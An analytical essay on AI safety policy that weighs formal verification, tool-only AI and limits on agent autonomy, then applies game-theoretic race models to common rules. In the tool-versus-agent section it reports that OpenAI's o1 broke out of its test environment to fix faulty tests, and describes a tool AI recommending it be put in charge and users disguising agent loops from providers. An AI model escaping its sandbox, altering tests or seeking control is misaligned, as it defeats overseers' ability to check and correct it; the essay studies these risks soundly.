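On an icy road the brakes may slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second then needs 100 metres to stop instead of 25, and it will hit an obstacle that it first detects 50 metres away. This can happen even though the proof contains no mistake, because its model of the road assumed stronger braking than the ice allows.

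The main objection to verified AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, Dickson argues, software could hardly collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to support strong guarantees. Making proofs cheaper doesn't help with either problem.

Engineers could prove that a DNA synthesizer always refuses the sequences on a list of known pathogens, but to prove that it never makes anything dangerous, they would need a model of how every possible molecule affects the human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that modelling biology in that much detail would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that nobody knows what much of human RNA does.

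A safety specification is also harder to write for AI than for a kernel. seL4's developers could decide what their kernel ought to do and write it down, but "harm" is vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer can specify something measurable instead, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system that optimises hard enough may meet that specification and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

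A broader version of the objection seems weaker. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who fears that a proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. A car's braking distance, for example, depends on whether the road is icy but is unlikely to be affected by a revision of quantum gravity.

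Advocates of verification have several answers to the main objection. One is to begin with narrow systems that can be verified without a theory of human biology or a definition of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues propose AI chips that work only in permitted places, and translating programs from one language to another with a proof that the old and new versions behave alike. A rewrite like Bun's suits this approach because the old program supplies most of the specification, though this includes any bugs that nobody has noticed.

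Another answer is to state how wrong the model might be and carry that doubt into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps should stay safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the system takes one step a second and ε is one in a million. The guarantee is then about 92% after a day and 7% after thirty days. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues, which reduces n for each proof. But a proof cannot supply ε, and a test that could detect errors as rare as one in three billion would take very long.

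A developer can also design for the worst case. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the system must handle safely. This removes the need to predict what anyone will do, but it reduces performance. If the car always drives as if the road were icy, it can travel at only 10 metres per second when it can see 25 metres ahead, half the speed that would be safe on a dry road. A system that had to allow for every possible human reaction to its advice might never give any.

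Finally, they argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit, and that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. The first point is fair, although real-world tests can include conditions nobody thought of, such as ice in a winter road test. The second is less convincing because an AI might predict people very well using a network that no inspector could read, and verification needs a model that people can check. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect there may be a trade-off between accuracy and readability in models of humans.

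### What money and a mandate can cover

Money can pay for proofs of well-specified software, the work of keeping them up to date, and the programs that check them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall over time because later systems could reuse the same specifications and methods, whereas thorough testing costs about the same for each new model. Tools that anyone may use, such as ARIA's, would also reduce large companies' advantage in meeting the one-off cost.

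A rule that applies to every developer can keep the performance lost to cautious assumptions from becoming a competitive disadvantage. If every car has to allow for ice, no manufacturer loses sales because its cars drive slowly, though passengers still arrive later. Such a rule would also be fairly easy to enforce, because inspectors can rerun a proof without trusting the company that wrote it. They would have to confirm separately that the proof applies to the system in use, which Ammann lists as an open problem.

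Nobody has yet produced a readable and accurate model of human behaviour, a formal definition of harm, or a proof that a large language model is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro also list the kind of secure hardware their plan depends on as a problem for future research. They expect a mandate to draw industry money into these problems, as drug approval drew money into clinical trials. However, drug companies already know how to run the trials they pay for, while these problems are still unsolved.

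A law requiring full verification of general-purpose AI today would ban it in practice, unless developers could choose their own specifications. If they could, a company might prove only that its chatbot never writes more than 10,000 words and call the product verified. A regulator would therefore have to set the specification, but at present it could do so only for narrow functions such as access control or emergency braking, where certification rules for safety-critical software offer a starting point.

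Narrow verified products can compete with other products of the same kind. For example, a buyer who fears attack may pay extra for a verified firewall. But Hatfield-Dodds calls verified tools "uncompetitive" as a substitute for general AI, and lower proof costs would not change that. A company that sold only verified tools would lose every customer who wanted help with a legal argument or a marketing plan, because nobody can state what a proof about either would have to show.

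## Tool-only AI and the cost of giving up agents

A company that sold tool-only AI could still offer a chatbot that helps with a legal argument or a marketing plan, so it would keep many customers whom a seller of verified tools would lose. It would give up the jobs that customers want AI to do without their involvement. How much business this is depends on how a rule distinguishes tools from agents.

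### Three definitions

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tool AI from agents while criticising the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for assuming that any general AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. A program first calculates which action would most increase some quantity, given its data. It is a tool if it then reports that action and its likely results to a person, and an agent if it carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

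Karnofsky thought a tool would not need to be confined, because it has no goal that it could advance by deceiving its user. Yudkowsky had argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky replied that programmers can usually separate calculation from execution and leave the execution out, though he was not highly confident that general intelligence could be separated this way. Today's language models only partly fit his description. They leave action to the user, but they don't normally show the options they rejected with a score for each, and he expected much of a tool's safety to come from that kind of openness.

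*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) classifies systems by the scope of their tasks. A service does a bounded job, such as translation, and many services together could do everything a general AI could do, including developing new services. Agents count as services if their abilities are stable and bounded. Drexler wants to avoid a single autonomous system that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals, but he concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents.

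In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to prevent any one AI system from having high levels of autonomy (acting without much human oversight), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them) all at once. His examples of tool AI include "competent but narrow and controllable agents". *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on tool AI, adds that people must stay centrally involved in important decisions, and that when a system does act alone, its developer must state how likely it is to exceed its limits and justify that estimate.

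Karnofsky and Drexler described how AI could develop, and Aguirre proposes regulating capability, mainly through caps on computing power and stricter liability. None of the three wrote a design rule. Strict tool-only AI is closest to Karnofsky's definition.

### Four systems under each definition

Suppose a chatbot, a coding agent that asks permission before each step, and an unattended research agent all run on the same general model with expert-level skills. A code completer, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, runs on a small model trained only on code.

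| System | Karnofsky | Drexler | Aguirre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code completer | Tool | Service | One strong property at most |
| Chatbot | Tool | Service, since each answer is a bounded task | General and intelligent; also autonomous if users can easily convert it |
| Coding agent that asks first | Unclear: a person decides, but the program acts | Service, if the task is bounded | All three, if users can easily switch off the approval step |
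| Unattended research agent | Agent | Service, if its question and budget are fixed | All three |

The definitions clearly agree only about the code completer. Karnofsky's definition doesn't settle whether the coding agent, which proposes an action and executes it when the user clicks a button, is a tool. He also allowed a tool's owners to relax control over one activity, data collection. They could review every proposal at first, then skip the reviews that had proved unnecessary. A product could turn from a tool into an agent this way without any single change that a regulator could identify.

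Under Aguirre's test, a system counts as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" long tasks without significant oversight. In March 2025 he gave GPT-4 as an example of a system that lacks autonomy. A chatbot whose model also powers agents would probably count as strongly autonomous, which would put it in the same risk tier as the unattended research agent. Aguirre would allow systems in that tier, but their developers would need government approval of a safety plan before training and a documented case that the risk is acceptably low before release.

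A self-driving car is an agent under Karnofsky's definition because it steers and brakes by itself, but Drexler and Aguirre would both allow it because its job is narrow.

### The case that agents beat tools

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, for two reasons. One is speed. If a person does part of a job, that part limits how fast the whole job can become, however fast the AI is. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

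speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

where h is the share of the time that the person takes at the start, and s is how many times faster the AI's part becomes. Suppose that an analyst and an AI each spend five minutes on a ten-minute task, so h is 0.5. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the task takes 5.5 minutes, and the analyst accounts for 91% of it. Each improvement in the AI gives the company more reason to remove the analyst.

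The person may also stop improving the result. In the computer-assisted chess that Branwen describes, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen's other reason is that choosing actions makes a system better at learning. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. Testing at random temperatures would take about a thousand trials. If the engineer always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, ten trials are enough, because each one halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Branwen cites a theoretical result of this form, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of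 ε falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

He also gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but needed to play against itself to become superhuman. He adds that an agent can in principle always match a tool, because it can decline to act whenever acting doesn't help, assuming it has enough data to learn when not to act.

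The argument about learning affects a tool-only rule less than the argument about speed does. Many of Branwen's examples are choices made inside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine or which data to train on. A rule about finished products would not restrict these choices, and a developer could train a model to act in simulations and then sell it only as a tool, though the model would already know how to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, goes further, claiming that training for effectiveness tends to make models behave like agents whatever their developers want. It mentions OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests.

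### Drexler's answer

Drexler separates learning from the use of what a system has learned. Self-driving cars, for example, act in the world but don't learn individually. Their developer pools the experience of all N cars, so it gathers data N times as fast as a single car could, spreads the cost of training over the whole fleet, and tests each update before release. Learning happens in the development process, which people can guide and monitor from outside its central loop, so he thinks oversight need not slow it down.

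He also sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. A board that takes a month to consider a merger would gain little from a system that decided in a second.

Drexler's argument is a good answer to the claim that companies need a single, general, self-directed agent. It is a much weaker defense of a tool-only rule, because the self-driving car is an agent. Drexler would let companies sell bounded agents, and he gives no reason to think customers would be content without them. He also expects somebody to build a general, self-directed agent unless others actively prevent it.

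### What agents were worth by 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can measure reliably.

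These results support Branwen, since a user who had to carry out every step of a 16-hour task would save much less time. But METR doesn't compare an agent with a person using a chatbot, so its results don't show how much people would lose under a tool-only rule.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for unattended work. Aguirre notes that a system must get each step right 97% of the time to complete a 20-step task about half the time. At 99.5% per step, it would complete 90% of such tasks. A person who catches errors is therefore most valuable while agents are unreliable, so the commercial reason to keep people involved weakens as models improve.

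Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic sells coding agents, and its figure doesn't show how closely people supervised the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks by OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention, so Drexler's expectation that human advice will often be worth its cost still held there.

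Revenue figures are limited evidence of the cost of giving up agents. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, but that figure covers the whole company and doesn't separate out agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

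The gains also shrink on the way to the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Amdahl's law offers one explanation. Suppose that coding takes a share p of the work behind a release, that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and that nothing else speeds up. Then

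1 / (1 − p + p / 2.8) = 1.3

which gives p ≈ 0.36. On these assumptions, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. Because 180% is the top of the range, this is an illustration and not an estimate.

Branwen could reply that people are the bottleneck in the other 64% of the work, so companies should automate that too. If they succeed, a tool-only rule will mean giving up more. In 2026, though, judging by the amount of code that agents write would greatly overstate what customers would lose without them.

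Aguirre thinks society may lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of general, autonomous, expert-level AI, because biologists and chemists with powerful tools can do much of the same work. He accepts that some cures would arrive later and considers this a real loss. His definition of tool AI includes narrow agents, so society would lose more under a strict tool-only rule than he describes.

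### STEM AI and microscope AI

Hubinger assessed two of the designs that go further than tool-only AI by also restricting what a model learns or who may use it. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a later proposal for a non-agentic system, would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

STEM AI is a design confined to science, engineering and mathematics. Developers inspect the model's internal workings to check that its reasoning stays within these subjects, because a model with no knowledge of people should be much less able to trick them. Hubinger thinks work such as protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything that other forms of advanced AI would produce. But the design cannot do any job that requires an understanding of people, including teaching, management, legal advice and alignment research.

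He also worries that STEM AI might produce technology that makes other advanced AI easier to build, without helping anyone make that AI safe. A rule that required STEM AI would therefore have to keep restricting other designs after it had succeeded. It would also need a separate limit on the AI's actions, because a model that knows only chemistry could still run a laboratory by itself.

Microscope AI, in which people study what a model has learned and never deploy it, gives up more, since it could not even hold a conversation with a customer. Hubinger thought its prospects in high-level decision-making would improve if buyers would pay extra for a human decision-maker who is easier to negotiate with. In 2020, developers already knew how to train powerful predictive models, but they did not know how expensive it would be to extract the models' knowledge in a form that people could use.

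The safety check may not work either. Developers are supposed to confirm that the model only makes predictions and doesn't optimise, or search for the best way to achieve something. But a model that can predict the best action for a given person probably has to search for it. Hubinger leaves open whether anyone can separate prediction from optimisation.

### How a tool becomes an agent

The kind of short program that could turn a boxed oracle into an agent also works on a chatbot. It repeats three steps:

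1. It sends the model a goal, a list of possible actions and a record of events so far, and asks for the next action.
2. It carries out the action, for example by running a test or sending an email.
3. It adds the result to the record and returns to the first step, until the model replies that it has reached the goal.

The model itself remains a tool under Karnofsky's definition, because it still only produces text. In 2025 Aguirre estimated a 90% probability that human-level agency would come from combining models with known techniques such as these wrappers.

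A tool AI may recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines a user who asks for the best plan for using the available resources. The AI is one of those resources and perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to put it in charge.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for signs of a loop in the requests it receives. Each request looks like an ordinary question, but a long series of them, with replies in a format that a computer can execute, reveals the loop. A user can disguise the pattern or spread it over several accounts. Strict blocking would also stop harmless programs, such as one that sorts ten thousand letters by subject. A user who has a copy of the model's parameters can run the loop without any provider seeing it.

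Aguirre's proposal puts the burden on the developer, whose system qualifies as passive only if it has very little ability to act or complete complex tasks without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". An inspector could check this by putting the model in a standard agent loop and measuring the length of the tasks it completes, as METR does. But this test would limit capability, and a model good enough to be an expert chatbot would probably fail it. A regulator would have to either accept weaker chatbots or allow strong ones and police how people use them.

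Policing how people use AI tools becomes riskier as the tools improve. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers banning agents while supporting tools, but predicts that people would build agents anyway. The first illegal agents could then use planning abilities already developed in the permitted tools. The post suggests that it might be better to speed up research on agents and slow down work on tools that plan. That conclusion depends on the ban failing. Karnofsky accepted that some developers might choose agents to win a race, but thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe ones.

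### A ban on agents or limits on autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues make a narrower proposal in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people give them. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which functions to run and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without human-set limits.

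One ethical analysis argues that the risks to people grow with each transfer of control to an AI agent, because the model's errors turn into actions that nobody has checked. Its objection is only to agents with the highest level of autonomy, and it finds a better balance of benefits and risks where people keep some control. The analysis doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

This position would slow companies down less than a ban on agents would. If each approval takes two minutes, a person who must approve all 300 steps of a coding task, as with a boxed oracle, spends ten hours on it. If the agent instead works freely on a test copy and needs approval only for the ten steps that change something outside it, oversight takes 20 minutes. A regulator could add a spending limit, a maximum running time and a list of systems that the agent may not touch. Companies would keep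 much of the speed that Branwen says they will compete for.

In return, the public would lose the assurance that somebody had considered every action. That assurance may be worth little when a reviewer has 300 approvals to give and stops reading after twenty. But limits on autonomy can also erode. Branwen sees signs that operational pressure is leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve actions without properly reviewing them. A rule could reserve particular decisions for people and require a record of each approval, though the record wouldn't show whether the person had read what they approved.

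## Calculating how much cost a common rule can carry

The disadvantages of the three designs are measured in different units. A boxed oracle requires hours of reading, a verified system requires years of proof, and tool-only AI can't do some jobs that agents could. Whether a developer can accept any of these disadvantages depends on what its rivals would gain in the meantime, and economists and game theorists have built several models of that choice. Most of the models concern the pace of development and none includes a particular design, so anyone applying them to a boxed oracle must first convert the reading time into a delay in development.

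### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety.

A case with two teams shows how much safety a lead allows. Let s be the probability that the winner's AI causes no disaster, and suppose that each point of safety reduces capability by one point. One team starts with a lead of Δ. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between them.

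If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for a payoff of almost s − Δ. If the other team lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

s > Δ / e

and the leader can't go above that level of safety without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), it can afford an AI that is only 20% likely to be safe. If e is 0.5, it can afford 40%. If e is 0.2 or less, the rival minds losing so little that the leader can afford complete safety.

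According to *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The paper also finds that the danger increases when teams know more about one another. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later found that this information can lower or raise the danger, because teams compete less when they discover a wide gap between them but cut corners when they discover they are close.

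These models show which way each factor pushes, but a point of capability has no exchange rate with months or dollars.

### A model measured in months

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows competing developers through a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A larger share brings it to the end sooner and, on Gan's baseline assumptions, adds to the danger for everyone. Its payoff is

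U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe occurs. The second is a discount for arriving late, and the third is what the developer expects to own at the end.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| T | Months the developer takes to finish the takeoff period | 18 |
| H | The industry's cumulative hazard over the period | 1.39 |
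| r | Discount rate per month | 0.25% |
| B | What a surviving developer is worth without the prize | (unit of value) |
| Π | The commercial prize for market leadership | 3B |
| π | The prize's share of total industry value, Π / (Π + NB) | 0.5 |
| p | The developer's chance of winning the prize | 1/3 if all are level |
| κ | How strongly the prize depends on arriving early | 0.075 per month |
| V | The cut in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay | 8.3% at racing speed |

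The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly risks, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75%. When all N developers go at the same speed, each one's system contributes 1/N of the total hazard.

Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime. In the baseline, a year of delay cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also prolongs exposure to each dangerous model. Without progress in safety research, delay would only add to this exposure, and there would be no reason to slow anyone down, even under a common rule.

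The parameter κ measures how much an earlier arrival helps a developer win customers. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a given rival by e^κ, or about 1.08, and a year's head start by 2.5. If κ were zero, the winner would be random, regardless of arrival dates. If it were very large, the first to arrive would almost certainly win.

### The two hurdles

Suppose three developers are level and one considers arriving a month later. Discounting reduces its payoff by 0.25%. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points. Because the prize is worth 3B, this lowers the developer's expected payoff of 2B by 0.05B, or 2.5%. In symbols, this second loss is κ(N − 1)π / N.

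In return, the industry's hazard falls by only V / N, because the developer has slowed one system out of three. It accepts the month if

V / N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π / N

and multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With the baseline values, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

Under a common rule, all three arrive a month later. Nobody's chance of the prize changes, and the whole of V counts as a benefit. The developers as a group gain from the month if

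V ≥ r

which is 0.25%. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%, a developer acting alone accepts a month of delay only if it brings the probability down to about 73% when everyone takes it. The group accepts a month that brings it down to 74.9%.

If the three developers race, they spend half their computing power on research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their joint payoff extends the time to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule can add no more than 12 months, it can cut that chance only to 47%. Gan counts only the developers' own gains and losses, leaving out patients waiting for a cure and everyone else a catastrophe would harm, so the 69 months don't show what would be best for society.

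### A design that takes a year longer

Now suppose that one of the three developers adopts a safe design that delays it by 12 months, while its rivals keep to their schedule. Its chance of the prize becomes

p = e^(−0.075 × 12) / (e^(−0.075 × 12) + 2) ≈ 0.41 / 2.41 ≈ 17%

and each rival's chance rises from 33% to about 42%. If all three adopt the design, each keeps its 33%.

The payoff formula also gives the safety benefit needed to make up for this. If the developer adopts the design alone, it expects to own about 1.5B instead of 2B, and discounting takes another 3%, so its payoff falls by 27%. It breaks even only if the chance of survival rises from 25% to about 34%. Because the developer controls only a third of the hazard, the design would have to remove about two thirds of the danger from its system. If all three developers adopt the design, they lose only the 3%. To break even, they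 need the chance of survival to rise only from 25% to 25.8%, which requires the design to remove about 2% of the danger from each system.

A year of slower research, with no new design, falls between these requirements. Gan's figure of 47% for a common 12-month delay implies that each system becomes a little under half as dangerous, with cumulative hazard falling from 1.39 to 0.63. That reduction is about 25 times what the group needs, but not enough for any developer to delay alone.

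### Turning other costs into delay

Some costs convert easily. If a design slows all of a developer's work by 20%, an 18-month programme takes 22.5 months, a delay of four and a half. For a design that needs more computing power, Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power spent on it, and that the total available doubles every six months. If a design needs k times as much computing power for the same research, the takeoff period T satisfies

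2^(T/12) = 1 + √k × (2^1.5 − 1)

which gives these delays:

| Computing power for the same research | Delay | Chance of the prize if one developer adopts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times | 2 weeks | 32% |
| 2 times | 4 months | 27% |
| 6.5 times | 12 months | 17% |
| 10 times | 15 months | 14% |

A common rule could sustain even the cost in the last row if the design cut cumulative hazard by about 3%. Christiano was much more pessimistic about a tenfold gap, but he was considering the cost of each task the finished system does, and he expected some developers to evade the rule. Under Gan's common rule, every developer complies.

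A proof requirement mainly causes delay. At the rate of the seL4 project, a team of 200 specialists would have needed about six years to verify a program the size of Bun. A developer that accepted a six-year delay alone would have a 0.2% chance of winning the prize. Three developers that accepted it together would lose about 16% of their payoff to discounting, and would break even if the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 70%.

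Human review of a boxed oracle's answers is harder to express in Gan's model, because it raises the price of each answer and the payoff excludes income from customers. Review counts as delay if it holds up the developer's own research. If it only makes the product more expensive, a planner would have to represent it as a smaller prize.

Tasks that a design can never do also reduce the prize. In the extreme case, tool-only AI can't win any of it. A developer that adopts the design alone keeps B but gives up an expected B, so its payoff halves. Even if its own system became perfectly safe, the chance of survival would rise only from 25% to 40%, too little to compensate. If all three developers adopt the design and the prize disappears, the industry's value also halves, but together they can double the chance of survival. They would break even if the probability of catastrophe fell from 75%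 to 50%. If that probability had started at 25%, no rule could make the design worthwhile for them, because a 75% chance of survival can't double.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two actors who gradually learn about a technology. In each period, they can wait, build the most capable version they know how to build, or build a weaker version they understand better. Building the more capable version improves an actor's chance of finishing first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that both would suffer. This choice resembles the one between a conventional system and a safe design more closely than Gan's choice of speed does.

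### Restraint by one developer

When one developer slows down, its rivals may respond. Gan holds one developer at a lower research share, lets the other two choose again from their usual 50%, and compares the result with a rule that imposes the same share on everyone:

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one restrained | Catastrophe probability, all restrained | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
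| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The 0.06% in the first row is the share under the best common rule, and for a single developer it is close to stopping. Its rivals slow down somewhat because they no longer need to hurry to catch up with a developer that has dropped out of contention. But most of the danger comes from the two systems it doesn't control. If the prize were smaller, the rivals could respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

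### A compulsory share for safety

Suppose a law makes every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, but doesn't limit their speed. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%, because the developers race faster, raising capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%. With a common rule on speed as well, the probability would be 4.1%.

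Gan finds that developers also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of research yields 25% more knowledge, the probability would fall to 63% at the old speed, but it falls only to 66% because developers move faster. A rule that required a safer design without limiting pace might lose part of its benefit in the same way, as developers hurried to make up the time they lost by complying.

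The 75% figure warrants some scepticism, though, because a developer that spends 25% on safety and 75% on research has nothing left to serve its customers. The model allows this only because customers bring in no money. A real company would have to stop well short of spending everything on safety and research.

Gan applies the result to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord leaves each developer free to choose its speed, so the hurdle stays at 8.3% a month and, in the model, the race doesn't slow. Audits could still reduce the danger by getting developers to do more safety work, up to the limits above. The model doesn't cover whether the audits would catch a dangerous system.

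Besides a common rule, Gan identifies one other arrangement that slows the race, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, and each developer's research adds to a danger that all of them share in full, so they choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

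### Where the numbers come from

These figures are illustrative and don't estimate what real companies would do. The 18 months, the 75% and the three developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the discount rate and the size of the prize. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and set κ to the value that makes them choose to do so. The 8.3% is therefore the hurdle that would explain such a fast race, and nobody has measured it.

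When Gan repeats the calculation with a lower chance of catastrophe at full speed, 25%, the hurdle for a racing developer drops to 1.7% a month, which is 6.9 times the common rule's hurdle instead of 33 times. Fear of catastrophe now holds the developers back less, so a weaker contest is enough to explain the same speed, and κ is just under 0.01. At that value, taking 12 months longer than its rivals lowers a developer's chance of the prize from 33% to only 31%.

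The drop to 17% depends on a κ that Gan inferred from an assumed speed and an assumed danger. Someone planning a rule would do better to estimate κ from market data, such as how often customers have switched to a better model that came out later. If they switch easily, a developer loses much less from a year's delay than in the baseline, and the case for a rule rests more on each developer's neglect of the danger it creates for the others.

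The calculation also fails below a full-speed probability of about 11.8%. No value of κ then makes developers choose the 50% share, because discounting and their neglect of the shared danger already push them past it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, though these don't assume a full-speed takeoff. The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

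### When developers can watch each other

Developers in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep to it, so each would gain by breaking a voluntary pledge to go slowly, and the pledge fails. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and respond to what they see, so restraint can last without a rule.

In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it really is:

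- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour, and lasting restraint isn't. Both firms would rather race together than keep to the threshold together.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria. If the rival holds back, holding back is best, and if the rival always races, so is racing.
- Above (1 − g)α, a firm would slow down at least briefly even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

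With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In the middle range, a common rule has less to do than Gan's numbers imply. It has to move the firms to the equilibrium where both comply, and then neither wants to go back as long as it can see its rival complying. Where the hazard is low, only outside enforcement would keep them complying.

Hidden progress weakens this result. Suppose a firm can keep a new model secret for L months. If it races while its rival keeps to the threshold, it gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival notices, so six months of secrecy at g = 0.5 give it a lead of three months of full-speed progress. At moderate hazard levels, firms keep to the threshold only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to embedded evaluators, as Amodei has also proposed.

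This seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information increases danger. In that paper, each team makes a single decision, using what it has learned beforehand to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a team can use the information to respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters the rival. A common rule would work more like the second model if inspectors reported often and the other developers could react.

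### How the number of developers matters

In Gan's baseline, the racing hurdle is 5.0% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. It rises because each new developer brings its own computing power and adds a rival from whom the others could take the prize, while every developer's share of the hazard shrinks. The result depends partly on how Gan counts danger. If each system carries a fixed hazard of its own, four developers may race less hard than three, although total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

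Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that fragmentation makes a race more dangerous, but they assume a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry. Each firm divides its part between speed and safety, and when more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. The paper's remedies include mergers and limits on resources, but none requires a particular AI design.

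Polborn, one of the three, had reached a different conclusion a year earlier. *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further competitors make everyone less reckless. In that model, all players end up equally active even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. A merger that reduces four developers to three could therefore help or harm, depending on which model is closer to the truth. Any common rule would bind the most reckless developer, which helps in Polborn's model.

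### Safety floors in a supply chain

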